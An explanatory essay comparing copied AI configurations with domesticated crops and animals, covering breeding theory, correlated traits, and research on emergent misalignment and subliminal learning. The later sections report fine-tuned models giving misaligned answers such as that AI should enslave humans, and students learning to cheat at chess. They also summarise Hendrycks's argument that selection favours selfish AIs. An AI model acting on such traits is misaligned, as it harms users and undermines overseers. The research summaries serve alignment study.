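# The Domestication Analogy for Obedient AI: Do Owners Who Choose What to Copy Remain the Breeders?

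## Domestication, and why copied AI is compared with crops and livestock

Domestication is the process by which some plants and animals came to live alongside people and changed over many generations to suit that life. It produced bread wheat, dairy cattle, sheepdogs and laying hens. Charles Darwin opened *On the Origin of Species* (1859) with the pigeon fanciers and stock breeders of his day because their work showed how much a population can change when someone chooses which of its members reproduce. Archaeologists and geneticists have since traced domestication back to times before anyone kept pedigrees, and they disagree about how much people then chose which plants and animals reproduced.

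More recently, people have compared artificial intelligence with domesticated crops and livestock. People who run AI systems keep and copy the ones that serve them and drop the rest, which is roughly what a farmer does with seed corn. The comparison can be reassuring, because people bred sheepdogs and sheepdogs work for them. It can also be worrying, because some scholars hold that crops and herds transformed the people who bred them. In the popular version of this claim, wheat domesticated humanity. Wheat would have done this without planning to, so the worry applies even to obedient AI, meaning AI that does what its owner intends and does not try to influence its own copying. The owner here is the person or organisation that runs the systems and decides which to keep, drop or copy.

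### The scale of the success

Domesticates, the plant and animal populations that generations of human management have changed, now dominate several of the groups they belong to. Livestock and pets make up 59 per cent of the world's mammals by biomass, the combined weight of all living members of a group. People make up 36 per cent, and wild mammals, including whales, 5 per cent. These shares come from Our World in Data's *Almost all of the world's mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (2025), which uses estimates that the biologist Lior Greenspoon and colleagues published in 2023. Cattle alone make up 38 per cent, slightly more than people.

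In 2025 Greenspoon's group published a reconstruction going back to 1850, when wild mammals still made up about half the total. The Weizmann Institute of Science's *Humanity Rises as Wildlife Recedes* (2025) reports that wild mammals have since fallen from about 200 million tonnes to 60 million, while the mass of domesticated mammals has grown by about 400 per cent and that of people by about 700 per cent. People and domesticated mammals together now weigh some 1.1 billion tonnes. Our World in Data warns that the older figures for wild animals are very uncertain, but no plausible correction would reverse the trend.

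Birds show the same pattern, but the estimates are less certain. Poultry outweigh wild birds by more than two to one on the central estimate, though the two methods behind it put wild birds at 5 million and 24 million tonnes. The database of the Food and Agriculture Organization of the United Nations (FAO) lists about 27 billion chickens alive in 2023, more than three for every person. That count is also uncertain because the data countries report vary in quality.

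Wheat occupies more land than any other commercial crop. Farmers harvested 219 million hectares of it in 2022, according to *Wheat a key crop for food security* (2025), a fact sheet from IWGSC, an international consortium that sequences the wheat genome. That is about the size of Greenland. FAO's *Agricultural production statistics 2010–2024* (2025) puts the harvested area of all the main primary crops at 1.5 billion hectares in 2024, so wheat takes up roughly one hectare in seven. Maize covers nearly as much land as wheat. *How much grain is produced on a global scale?*, from UFOP, a German association for oil and protein crops, gives forecasts of 220 million hectares for wheat and 210 million for maize.

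These figures measure how successfully domesticated animals have been copied, not how well they live. Only the first kind of success carries over to software. Most chickens raised for meat die within weeks of hatching, and their population can be enormous even if each bird's life is wretched. Domesticated animals also did not replace wild ones one for one. People added energy through fossil fuels, synthetic fertiliser and cleared land, and the total weight of land mammals roughly quadrupled after 1850.

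### What copying has to do with evolution

In *The Selfish Gene* (1976), Richard Dawkins called things that succeed in this way replicators. A replicator is anything whose structure passes into copies and whose features affect how many copies there are. A gene that thickens a sheep's fleece is a replicator if shepherds breed from thick-fleeced sheep. A serial number stamped on a million identical bolts is not one, because the number doesn't affect how many bolts the factory makes.

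Replicators that differ from one another tend to evolve. The geneticist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for this in *The Units of Selection* (1970). The members of a population must vary, the variants must differ in how much they survive and reproduce, and that difference must be heritable, so that the offspring of a prolific variant tend to be prolific too. When all three conditions hold, the population shifts towards the variants that reproduce more. The conditions do not require genes, living things or anyone's purpose.

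A small copying advantage, if it lasts, is enough for one variant to far outnumber another. Suppose each copy of variant A leaves *a* copies per round, each copy of variant B leaves *b*, and the two start equally common. After *n* rounds there are (*a*/*b*)ⁿ copies of A for each copy of B. If A leaves eleven copies for every ten that B leaves, then after fifty rounds A outnumbers B by about 117 to one. A person who compared their copying rates in any single round might hardly notice the difference.

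Artificial selection meets the same three conditions, but reproduction is unequal because a person picks the parents. Darwin used breeding as an analogy for what happens in nature. In *A universally applicable definition for domestication*, Lord, Larson and colleagues (2025) argue that this analogy created a false dichotomy between domestication, seen as deliberate, and the rest of evolution. They treat human preference as one more feature of the environment in which a population reproduces. They also point out that a trait's usefulness to people is poor evidence that anyone deliberately bred for it. Large grains raise a farmer's yield, but measurements of ancient grain suggest that they arose from competition between seedlings on cultivated ground, not from selection for yield.

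In AI, the thing that multiplies is best described as a configuration, which consists of a model's weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine how it responds) and the instructions, tools and permissions that fit it for a job. Suppose an insurer sets up a model to help with claims by writing two pages of instructions, connecting it to the claims database and allowing it to approve payments under £500. The insurer can start a hundred more instances the same afternoon with the same weights and instructions. It can also save the set-up as a template for its motor and travel departments, or license it to another insurer. Whenever somebody rewrites an instruction, substitutes a newer model or raises the payment limit, they create a new variant. Managers then keep the variants that clear the backlog and switch off the others.

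Lewontin's conditions hold in such a case, and heredity is more exact than in any animal, since a digital copy is normally identical to the original. But the fit is imperfect in two ways. First, a hundred extra instances may reflect only a hailstorm and a flood of claims. Such growth counts as selection only if a different configuration would have received fewer copies in the same circumstances. Second, the variation has a different source. A wheat plant's offspring differ from it through mutation and the reshuffling of genes, which happen regardless of what the farmer wants, whereas an engineer who edits an instruction is usually trying to improve it. Selection can work on designed variants as readily as on accidental ones, but when configurations get better at their jobs, much of the improvement may come from the editing and little from selection.

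### The dispute over the word

Whether any of this counts as domestication depends on the definition, and specialists do not agree on one. The archaeologist Charles Reed called the matter a "semantic bog" in 1978 and stayed out of the debate. In *Seeking consensus on the domestication concept*, Spengler, Tang and colleagues (2025) collected dozens of published definitions and found that most combine a few of nine conditions. These include that the change must benefit people, that people must have intended it, and that one organism must control the other.

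Control is the most familiar of these. On this view, a domestic animal is one whose feeding, safety and reproduction people manage, and a domestic plant is one that people must sow or propagate. The biologist Michael Purugganan proposed a version in 2022 that does not require people. In his version, one organism protects, feeds and controls another, and eats it or extracts something from it in return, as certain ants do with the fungi they grow. Charles Clement, who studies the crops of the Amazon, objected that control is unnecessary. Purugganan answered that control is what sets domestication apart from other partnerships. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich also use the control definition when they compare AI with domestic animals.

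Many familiar domesticates fail this test. Lord and colleagues cite figures showing that between 76 and 83 per cent of the world's dogs live outside direct human control, and free-living pigs, cats, goats and donkeys persist in large numbers despite campaigns to cull or sterilise them. A definition based on modern poultry farming would also misdescribe how people's relationship with chickens began. Dry rice farming attracted the red junglefowl, the chicken's ancestor, to human settlements, and more than 500 years passed before people there regularly ate the birds.

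A second family of definitions starts from mutualism, a relationship between two species in which both reproduce more than they would apart. The best-known version is in David Rindos's *The Origins of Agriculture* (1984), which treated domestication as the joint evolution of a plant and the animal that feeds on it, protects it and spreads its seed. Rindos wrote that one could equally well say that "the plants chose humans to protect and disseminate them". He was describing the same events from the plants' side, and did not attribute intentions to them. The archaeologist Melinda Zeder still included influence over reproduction in a 2015 definition that many others have adopted. In her definition, one partner takes on a significant role in the other's breeding and care to secure a resource, and the second partner gains an advantage over members of its species that stay outside the arrangement.

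The term "domestication" has even been applied to a relationship between fish and shrimps. *Domestication via the commensal pathway in a fish-invertebrate mutualism* (Brooker, Casey and colleagues, 2020) describes longfin damselfish on a reef off Belize, which tend patches of algae and chase other fish away from them, and the swarms of tiny mysid shrimps that gather over the patches by day. In choice tests, the shrimps swam towards the smell of the damselfish but did not respond to the smell of the algae. Predators struck at the swarms significantly more often when the researchers removed the damselfish, but not when they left the damselfish in place. Damselfish with shrimps chased more often and spent less time feeding, yet they had larger energy stores, apparently because the shrimps' waste fertilised the algae. Brooker and colleagues call this domestication, although they treat control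 of reproduction as something that may develop later, and nothing they observed suggests that the fish choose which shrimps breed.

Mutualism is hard to prove, however, because it requires a net gain in reproduction on both sides. Domestication also brought harms, such as worse teeth and new diseases, and Lord and colleagues doubt that anyone can calculate the net effect for people and farm species. They define domestication without requiring mutualism, as evolution in response to an environment that human activity has created, and they consider a population domestic once it cannot sustain itself anywhere else. By this definition house cats are domestic but horses are not, because feral herds descended from domesticated horses maintain themselves without people.

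Spengler and colleagues go further, keeping only two of the nine conditions: that the change be heritable and that it occur across a population. They define domestication as any inherited change in a population's observable features, physical or behavioural, that results from its interactions with people. In *Unravelling domestication*, the introduction to the same journal issue, Gillis, Dal Corso and colleagues (2025) write that this definition covers cats, rats, birds at feeders and body lice. It also includes game animals whose horns have shrunk under trophy hunting, although no hunter wanted smaller horns. Spengler's group recommends writing that wheat evolved traits of domestication. They consider "ancient people domesticated wheat" a mistake, because the active verb assumes an intention that the evidence may not support.

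The two proposals appeared on the same day in May 2025 and drew a joint rebuttal the next year. G. Y. Kosovsky and two colleagues objected that domestication is too consequential an event to treat mainly as a matter of formal definition, and that Spengler's version erases the line between domesticated species and those that merely live around people. In *Invited reply*, Spengler and Oliveira accepted the second criticism as "largely correct" but devoted most of their space to Lord's proposal, which they consider needlessly complicated. In their best example, Spengler remembers cats living deep in the forests of upstate New York in his youth. Coyotes have since returned under conservation measures, and feral cats are now rarely seen there. By Lord's test, protecting coyotes made the cats more domestic, even though the cats themselves had not changed. A defender could fairly reply that Lord's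 test measures a population's relationship to its surroundings, so the result should change when the surroundings do. But then being domestic in this sense has little to do with anyone having bred the animal.

The breeder is whoever decides which variants reproduce, and whether that describes people depends on how domestication is defined. If domestication means human control of reproduction, people are the breeders of every domesticate by definition, and a population that escaped their control would not be a counterexample because it would no longer count as domesticated. If it means mutualism, each partner affects the other's numbers, and the question of who breeds whom stays open; on the Belize reef, nobody seems to be the breeder. If it means any heritable change that people cause, the selection can come from a sooty wall as well as from a pigeon fancier. Calling AI domesticated therefore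 does not settle whether its owners are its breeders. The argument that AI is domesticated, that domestication is control, and that owners are therefore in control assumes its conclusion in the second step. The opposite argument, that domestication always works in both directions and so AI must be domesticating its owners, has the same defect.

### Butler's reversal

The suspicion that machines might one day domesticate people is much older than AI. In June 1863 *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed a letter titled *Darwin among the Machines* by Samuel Butler, a sheep farmer who later became known as a novelist. Butler, who had read *On the Origin of Species* soon after it came out, proposed treating machines as a new kingdom of life, with families and lines of descent (the pocket watch from the clock, for instance). He predicted that machines would succeed humanity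 as the dominant form of life, and that man would become to the machine what the horse and the dog are to man. He expected people to be comfortable under this arrangement because they treat their own horses and cattle kindly on the whole, out of self-interest, and machines would have the same reason to look after people.

Butler saw the obvious objection that machines do not breed. He granted that they depended entirely on people to reproduce, but thought this changed little, because people had also come to depend on machines, and more people every day spent their working lives tending them. The letter ends by calling for the destruction of every machine. Butler added that if this proved impossible, it would show that people's servitude to machines had already begun.

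It is debatable how seriously Butler meant this argument, which he reworked as satire in his novel *Erewhon* (1872). The argument also has a gap. People could not give up sewers or the plough without disaster either, yet few would say that these have domesticated them. Dependence on a thing shows that giving it up would do harm, but not that the thing's own success has begun to determine what people choose to make next. Butler did, though, distinguish control over reproduction from the practical ability to refuse it. Definitions of domestication tend to conflate the two, but people can control every act of reproduction and still have lost the practical ability to stop.

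### Three questions

Three questions, asked of any crop, herd or configuration, get at the substance without a prior ruling on the word.

Control over which variants are copied varies. A named person with a stud book decides which racehorses breed. Most of the world's dogs largely choose their own mates, within limits that people set by feeding some dogs and killing others. For an AI configuration, the decision may rest with the owner who uses it, a supplier, or a manager who approves whatever the last department approved.

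How much choice owners have depends on what they would lose by not copying the variant that is spreading. A Victorian fancier who gave up tumbler pigeons lost a hobby, but a village that gave up wheat lost its food once it had more people than the surrounding woods could feed. No one forced either to continue, but only the fancier had much of a choice.

The selection criterion is the feature that actually determines which variants multiply, whether or not anyone states it. A company may announce that it keeps its most accurate assistant but in practice renew whichever one produces the fewest complaints. The criterion is then the absence of complaints, and an assistant that agrees with everybody will do well by it. A criterion can multiply a variant without benefiting it, as when chickens are bred for fast growth, which benefits the producer and the shopper but not the bird. It can also fail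 to benefit the person who applies it.

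## How selective breeding works, and the traits it brings along unchosen

For centuries breeders worked from experience alone. In the nineteenth century Charles Darwin collected what they knew, and in the twentieth century, geneticists developed equations to predict how much a chosen trait will change in one generation and which other traits will change with it. Those other traits matter for the comparison with AI, because an owner who copies a configuration for one quality also copies the rest of it.

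### Methodical and unconscious selection

In *The Origin of Species by means of Natural Selection*, Darwin distinguished two ways people change a breed. In methodical selection, a breeder has a new strain in mind and picks parents to produce it. In unconscious selection, people try to own good animals and breed from the best they have. In Darwin's example, a man who keeps pointers gets the best dogs he can and later breeds from his own best. He has no wish to alter the breed, but Darwin inferred that centuries of this would improve and modify it. Unconscious selection mattered more for Darwin's purpose, which was to show that species could change without a plan.

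Darwin's best evidence came from two flocks of Leicester sheep. A Mr Buckley and a Mr Burgess each kept sheep descended from the stock of Robert Bakewell, the most famous breeder of the previous century, and bred them pure for more than fifty years. Nobody who knew the trade suspected either man of bringing in outside blood. Yet the flocks came to look like two different varieties. Darwin took the case from the veterinary writer William Youatt and stressed that the two men could not have expected this result, or even wished for it.

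In *The Variation of Animals and Plants under Domestication* (1868), Darwin added that unconscious selection blends into methodical selection and that only the extreme cases are easy to tell apart. The book also lists traits that vary together for no obvious reason. For example, white cats with blue eyes are usually deaf, and hairless dogs tend to have missing or deformed teeth. Darwin documented these correlations but had no theory of heredity that explained them.

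A company that keeps whichever assistant its staff like best and copies it to the next department is like the man in Darwin's example who breeds from his best pointers. The company may have no view about what its AI should be like in five years.

### How far a population moves

The standard prediction for one generation of selection is the breeder's equation:

R = h²S

S, the selection differential, is the chosen parents' trait average minus the average of their population. R, the response, is how far the next generation's average moves. h², the heritability, is the fraction of the variation in a trait that comes from genetic differences parents reliably pass on.

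Suppose a flock of chickens averages 2,000 g and the farmer breeds only from birds that average 2,400 g. S is 400 g, so if heritability is 0.4, R is 0.4 × 400 = 160 g, and the next generation averages 2,160 g. The other 240 g are not inherited because some of the chosen birds were heavy for reasons they could not pass on, such as a good place at the feeder or a lucky combination of genes that broke up when the birds reproduced. If the farmer selects just as hard in each generation and heritability stays at 0.4, ten generations add 1,600 g.

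The calculation doesn't include the farmer's intentions, so a farmer with scales and a target weight gets the same response as one who just keeps the heaviest birds for breeding, provided the parents are equally heavy. Heritability is specific to one population in one set of conditions, and it can fall as selection uses up the genetic differences it acts on.

Maize breeders in Illinois have tested how long selection can continue. In 1896 C. G. Hopkins of the University of Illinois measured the protein in ears of one variety, Burr's White. According to *RNA Interference Can Rebalance the Nitrogen Sink of Maize Seeds*, he bred one strain from the ears highest in protein and another from the lowest. His successors repeated the selection every year, and a parallel experiment selected for oil in the same way. The original maize contained 8 to 12 per cent protein and 4 to 6 per cent oil. After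 a hundred generations, *Recurrent Selection for Transgene Activity Levels in Maize Results in Proxy Selection* reports, the high strains had reached 32 per cent protein and 20 per cent oil, and the low strains had fallen to 4 and 1 per cent.

After a century, the lines selected for higher values were still responding, but those selected for lower values had stopped. *Understanding and using quantitative genetic variation* reports that the low-oil line had almost no oil left and suggests that the low-protein line had reached the minimum a seed needs to stay viable. Even then, the strains had not run out of genetic variation. When researchers reversed selection at about the 48th generation, the low lines rose again quickly, as *Heterosis and Hybrid Crop Breeding* notes, though nobody had added new plants. One reason is that many genes are involved. A cross between the high-oil and low-oil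 lines revealed at least 50 stretches of DNA that contribute to the difference, and according to *Quantitative Genetics in the Genomics Era*, none accounts for more than 2 per cent of it.

The protein strains also show how narrowly selection follows what people measure. Hopkins and his successors selected for total protein and got a great deal of it, but most of the extra protein in the high strain consists of prolamins, storage proteins with very little lysine. These proteins improve the feed least, because lysine is the nutrient that animals fed on maize most often lack.

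### Correlated responses

Selection on one trait moves others when the same genes affect both, or when the genes for each lie close together on a chromosome and tend to pass to offspring as a block. Breeders call the change in the second trait a correlated response. If they select on trait X, the expected change in trait Y over one generation is

CR = i × h_X × h_Y × r × σ_Y

Here i is the intensity of selection, which is S divided by the standard deviation of X. The terms h_X and h_Y are the square roots of the two heritabilities, and σ_Y is the standard deviation of Y. The genetic correlation, r, runs from −1 to 1 and measures how the inherited parts of the two traits vary together.

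Suppose the weights in the same flock have a standard deviation of 250 g, so that i is 400 ÷ 250 = 1.6. Let Y be how long a bird stands before it sits down, with a standard deviation of 100 seconds and a heritability of 0.25. If heavy birds tend to have genes for weaker legs, so that r is −0.3, the correlated response is 1.6 × 0.63 × 0.5 × (−0.3) × 100, or about −15 seconds per generation, even though the farmer has never measured standing time. If r were zero, the formula would predict no change in standing time.

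The most famous claim of a correlated response comes from an experiment that the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began at Novosibirsk in 1959, breeding silver foxes for tameness alone. His colleague Lyudmila Trut, who ran the experiment after his death, described it in *Early Canid Domestication* (1999). The experiment started with 30 males and 100 females from a fur farm in Estonia. An experimenter offered food to each pup while trying to stroke it, and graded its reaction. Usually no more than 5 per cent of the males and about 20 per cent of the females went on to breed. The foxes lived in cages with little human contact, so that the effects of training would not be mistaken for inherited tameness. Trut estimated that about 35 per cent of the variation in their reactions was heritable. By the tenth generation, 18 per cent of the pups were in the tamest class, which whimpered for attention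 and licked their handlers. By the late 1990s, 70 to 80 per cent were in that class.

White patches, curled tails and floppy ears also appeared, although nobody had selected for them. This made the foxes the main experimental support for a domestication syndrome, which Gillis and colleagues define as the changes in body and behaviour that distinguish domesticates from their wild ancestors. Trut's figures are more modest than the popular story. About 12 per cent of the tame foxes had a white star on the forehead and about 9 per cent had a curled tail, compared with under 1 per cent of ordinary farm foxes for each trait. Floppy ears were hardly more common in the tame foxes, at 0.23 per cent compared with 0.17 per cent.

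In *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (2019), Kathryn Lord, Greger Larson and two colleagues challenged this account of the fox experiment. They traced the Russian foxes to fur farms on Prince Edward Island in Canada, where people had bred foxes since the late nineteenth century. Photographs from the island in the 1920s show tame foxes and foxes with white spots. Belyaev therefore did not start with wild animals, and at least some of the supposed by-products of his selection were older than his experiment. They also looked for the domestication syndrome in other species and found little evidence that its traits had arisen together at domestication. Melinda Zeder replied in *Straw Foxes* (2020) that they had demanded a uniformity that supporters of the idea never claimed.

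The critique does not undermine the evidence that tameness increased. Nor does it rule out a correlated response, since an old trait can still become more common because it is inherited together with tameness. But one tame line is not enough to show that this happened, because rare coat patterns can also spread by chance in a small breeding population. Only several tame lines bred separately could show whether the white star is inherited with tameness or spread because a few animals that happened to carry it left many descendants.

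Meat chickens, or broilers, provide a better-controlled comparison. The University of Alberta keeps one strain that nobody has selected since 1957 and another unselected since 1978. *Growth, efficiency, and yield of commercial broilers from 1957, 1978, and 2005* (2014), by Martin Zuidhof and colleagues, compares these with the Ross 308, a 2005 strain that a breeding company supplies to farmers. The researchers raised 180 chicks of each strain on the same modern feed. At 56 days the birds averaged 905 g, 1,808 g and 4,202 g respectively. The newest strain needed only about half as much feed as the oldest for each kilogram of growth. Comparing the strains on modern feed alone may not be entirely fair, but Gerald Havenstein and colleagues had already tested old and new birds on both old and new feed in 2003. They attributed 85 to 90 per cent of the change to genetics.

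Breeders intended the extra weight but had no reason to want the leg trouble that came with it. Toby Knowles and colleagues scored the walking of 51,000 birds in British flocks for *Leg Disorders in Broiler Chickens* (2008). At an average age of 40 days, 27.6 per cent walked poorly and 3.3 per cent could barely walk. Lighting and feed also affected the scores, so genes are only part of the explanation. A correlated response doesn't have to continue for ever, because a breeding company can measure legs as well as weight and select on both, though progress on weight is then usually slower.

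William Muir's experiment with laying hens, published in 1996 as *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, concerned what the breeder measures: one bird or a whole cage. Hens that share a cage peck one another, sometimes to death, and a hen may lay more by driving her neighbours from the feed. If hen *i* lives with *n* − 1 others, her egg count can be written as

P_i = D_i + (the sum of A_j over her cage-mates) + E_i

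D is the effect of a hen's genes on her own laying, A is the effect of her genes on each neighbour's laying, and E is everything else. A breeder who picks the hens with the highest P favours a high D even when A is strongly negative. But a hen contributes D + (*n* − 1)A to the cage's total laying, so in a crowded cage, a flock bred from the best individual layers can lay less.

Muir housed hens in family groups and kept or rejected each family based on how the whole group did. The hens' beaks were left untrimmed, so they could seriously injure one another. Within a few generations, annual mortality fell from 68 per cent to 8.8 per cent, and eggs per hen housed rose from 91 to 237 a year. Better conditions in the later years may explain part of the fall in deaths. Muir kept the unselected hens one to a cage, so the experiment cannot show whether pecking would have declined without selection.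 But the hens caged alone died at about the same rate as the selected hens in shared cages, which suggests that selection had removed most of the extra danger of sharing a cage.

The same mistake is easy to make with software. Suppose an insurer ranks configurations of its claims software by cases closed per hour, and one scores well by referring every doubtful case to the fraud department. That configuration is obedient, but a hundred copies of it will send the fraud department more cases than it can handle. The insurer would discover this problem only by testing the two departments together.

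### When the copy is exact

Chickens and maize mix their genes each generation, which gradually separates traits that do not share genes. Clonal crops are propagated without this mixing. The Cavendish banana, which makes up about half of the world's banana crop and nearly all its exports, has three sets of chromosomes and produces no viable seed. Growers plant offshoots or laboratory-raised plantlets, so every plant has the same genes apart from occasional mutations.

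Cloning changes which measure of heritability applies. In the chicken flock, h² includes only the genetic effects that survive the reshuffling of genes. A cloned plant passes on all its genetic effects, including those from lucky combinations of genes, so the breeder can use the broad-sense heritability, H², which is the share of variation due to genetic differences of any kind. H² is never smaller than h² and is often larger, so cloning is a quick way to preserve an outstanding plant's genetic advantages.

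Cloning also copies the plant's faults. Until the 1950s the export trade grew another clone, Gros Michel, but a soil fungus that causes Panama disease ruined it. Growers turned to Cavendish because it resisted the strains then circulating, but a newer strain, Tropical Race 4, kills Cavendish too. Nobody chose that weakness, and it need not be genetically correlated with yield or flavour. Unrelated traits more or less average out in a flock with hundreds of parents, but a plantation descended from one plant inherits all of that plant's traits.

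AI configurations are copied exactly, as cloned bananas are, but the results of an owner's tests vary by chance. An owner comparing configurations has to work out whether one did better because it is a better configuration or because it was given easier work, just as a plant breeder comparing clones in a field has to separate the effects of genes from those of soil.

The breeder's equation still applies, with the test's reliability in place of heritability. Suppose the insurer tries several configurations, each on a different random set of 100 past claims. They get 80 right on average, the best gets 90, and their true abilities have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. With only 100 claims each, chance adds a standard deviation of about 4 points. The variance of the scores is then 3² + 4² = 25, of which 9, or 36 per cent, reflects real differences. The winner beat the average by 10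 points, but the insurer should expect its copies to beat the average by only about 3.6. With 1,600 claims each, chance would add a standard deviation of only 1 point, and the reliable share of the variance would rise to 90 per cent.

A field trial takes a season, but the insurer can run another thousand old claims through its configurations overnight, so owners can select for what they measure far more accurately than a farmer can. More testing of the same kind doesn't help them select for qualities they don't measure. If the winning configuration also writes curt letters to bereaved claimants, a hundred copies of it will too. The winner may also do worse on next year's claims if they differ from the old ones, just as a crop variety that does best at a research station can do poorly on a hillside.

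### Traits that travel together in trained models

Copying leaves a configuration as it is. But suppliers and some owners also train models further, and further training can change traits that nobody meant to touch. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, treat this as a form of selection. In reinforcement learning a model produces many answers, a scoring rule rewards some of them, and training makes answers like those more probable. The members of the population are the possible answers, and their "reproduction" is the change in how likely the model is to produce them. For the average level T of any trait, they derive

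ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E(ω Δs)

where ω is the factor by which training multiplies an answer's probability and s is how strongly the answer shows the trait. This is the Price equation, which the population geneticist George Price published in 1970 and from which the breeder's equation follows under simple assumptions about inheritance. The second term covers changes in the trait score of a given answer. A rude answer remains rude whichever version of the model writes it, so for such traits the term is zero. The first term says that a trait becomes commoner if answers that show it tend to gain probability, whether or not the scoring rule mentions it.

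They tested this on a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, which they trained on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a hint from the user, and the reward depended only on whether the answer was right. When at least half the training hints were correct, the trained models followed almost every wrong hint in a later test. The equation tracked the change closely. The unwanted habit was useful in training because a model that is bad at arithmetic does better by trusting a hint that is right half the time than by guessing among four options. An owner who looked only at the rising score would have thought the model was getting better at arithmetic.

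Such habits can also be trivial. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) examined Tülu 3, a family of models that share most of their training data, and found that models of every size had learned accidental patterns. One was to leave out the usual polite introduction when a request contained the phrase "Write a Python function". The smallest model had learned the patterns most consistently, but the model with 405 billion parameters had learned them too.

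The most dramatic case is emergent misalignment. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means that they trained the finished model further, in this case on 6,000 programming tasks whose answers contained security holes without any warning about them. The resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time. It also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, for instance that AI should enslave humans. On a set of selected questions, 20 per cent of its answers were harmful, compared with none of the original model's. The rate was about 50 per cent when the later GPT-4.1 was fine-tuned in the same way. Such a model is no longer obedient AI, but it is evidence that seemingly unrelated behaviours can be linked inside a model.

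In control experiments, models trained on secure code did not change in this way, and neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, say for a class on security. Betley and colleagues conclude that the apparent intent behind the code made the difference. Other groups have found internal features that resemble a "toxic persona" and become stronger when a model learns to write insecure code. If this explanation is right, bad code and bad advice share a cause inside the model, much as two traits of an animal can share a gene.

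Later work suggests that the effect is less general than it first appeared. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, repeated the insecure-code training on twelve open models and found a consistent effect in only two, both with more than 200 billion parameters. They also note that the 20 per cent figure comes from eight questions the original team picked for interesting behaviour, and that the rate on 48 questions fixed in advance was 6 per cent. However, *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) found a stronger effect in a smaller model, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, whose rate of misaligned answers rose from zero to 40.7 per cent after training on risky financial advice. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that measured rates shift substantially when a different judge scores the same answers.

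Researchers disagree about whether a trainer can get the wanted skill without the misalignment that comes with it. Betley's team thought stopping the training early would not reliably help, because the skill and the misalignment did not emerge at clearly separate times in the model they followed. Schreiber and Goldstein found that in five of the seven cases where misalignment appeared, stopping early avoided it while keeping at least 90 per cent of the skill. They studied many more models, but they counted a stopping point as "safe" if a test found no statistically significant harm, and such a test could miss a small effect. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) gives a reason for caution about cures in general. A few good examples seemed to reverse the damage almost at once, but much of this apparent recovery depended on the length of the answers. With lengths evened out, the models could go back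 and forth repeatedly between damage and recovery.

Traits can even pass from one model to another through data that seem unrelated to them. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) call this subliminal learning in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. They told a "teacher" model that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They discarded anything that was not a plain number sequence, then fine-tuned a "student", a fresh copy of the same original model, on 10,000 of the remaining sequences. The student named the owl when asked for its favourite animal more than 60 per cent of the time, up from 12 per cent. When the teacher was a model made misaligned by training on insecure code, about 10 per cent of the student's answers were misaligned, against less than 1 per cent for students of normal teachers. The team had also removed numbers with sinister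 associations, such as 666, but the misalignment still passed to the student.

The transfer worked when teacher and student started from the same weights and mostly failed between different models. Cloud and colleagues prove a theorem that helps explain this. If teacher and student begin with identical weights and the teacher takes one small training step, then a small step by the student towards imitating the teacher, on any data, cannot point away from the teacher's step and will almost always point partly along it. Learning the teacher's numbers therefore also moves the student towards the teacher's other habits. Shared starting weights are most likely when suppliers train new models on the output of their own older ones, as they often do.

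Researchers also disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute it to LoRA, a common shortcut in which the trainer leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. In their tests the effect was strongest with a medium-sized add-on and vanished when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the model's standing instructions. A student model that had picked up a preference for wolves named the wolf in 50.4 per cent of answers under the instructions used in training. Without instructions it did so in 12.9 per cent, compared with 8.9 per cent for the untrained model. But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found transfer when training all the weights of a small model, so the word "artifact" in the title of Nief's paper is too strong. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects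 Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites evidence that traits can pass between different models if the teacher answers a broad enough range of questions.

More complicated traits can also pass from teacher to student. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained only on numbers from that teacher answered in French on 23.5 per cent of such prompts, and never when the name was a man's. Against a chess program that a model could beat only by cheating, students of a cheating teacher tried to cheat in 58.3 per cent of games, compared with 10.9 per cent for the original model. Transfer was always partial, and some experiments needed special training methods to produce it.

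These findings resemble correlated responses in that people trained for one thing and got another. Unlike in breeding, however, the student in the owl experiment acquired its trait through inheritance alone, with no selection among rivals. Breeders can also use the records of related animals to estimate genetic correlations and predict which traits a selection programme will affect. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) has begun to tabulate such links for models, showing which preferences tend to bring similar ones with them, but for most traits people still discover the link only after training.

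Links between traits can be far easier to break in a model than in an animal. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) describes a model that researchers trained only on answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary training taught it both habits. When the instructions during training said that the model always responds in Spanish, it later wrote mostly in capitals but not in Spanish. When they mentioned capitals instead, it wrote mostly in Spanish but not in capitals. One sentence separated two traits that occurred together in every example, whereas a chicken breeder who wanted to separate fast growth from weak legs would need many generations of measured birds. The separation in the model may be shallow, since Schreiber and Goldstein note that targeted prompts can bring a suppressed habit back.

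## Whether people are still the breeders of AI

The breeder's equation predicts the same change in a flock whether a shepherd, a hard winter or a fall in the price of wool removes the same sheep from breeding, but only the shepherd could have decided otherwise. Since 2023, researchers have argued about whether the companies that build and copy AI systems have a similar choice, or whether competition determines which systems are copied and the companies merely carry out the selection.

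### The case for natural selection

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety argues that natural selection may come to dominate AI development, because rivalry between companies and between armed forces weakens each developer's safety measures. He also argues that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. If both claims are right, the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish, since selfish systems will spread faster than any unselfish ones that developers build.

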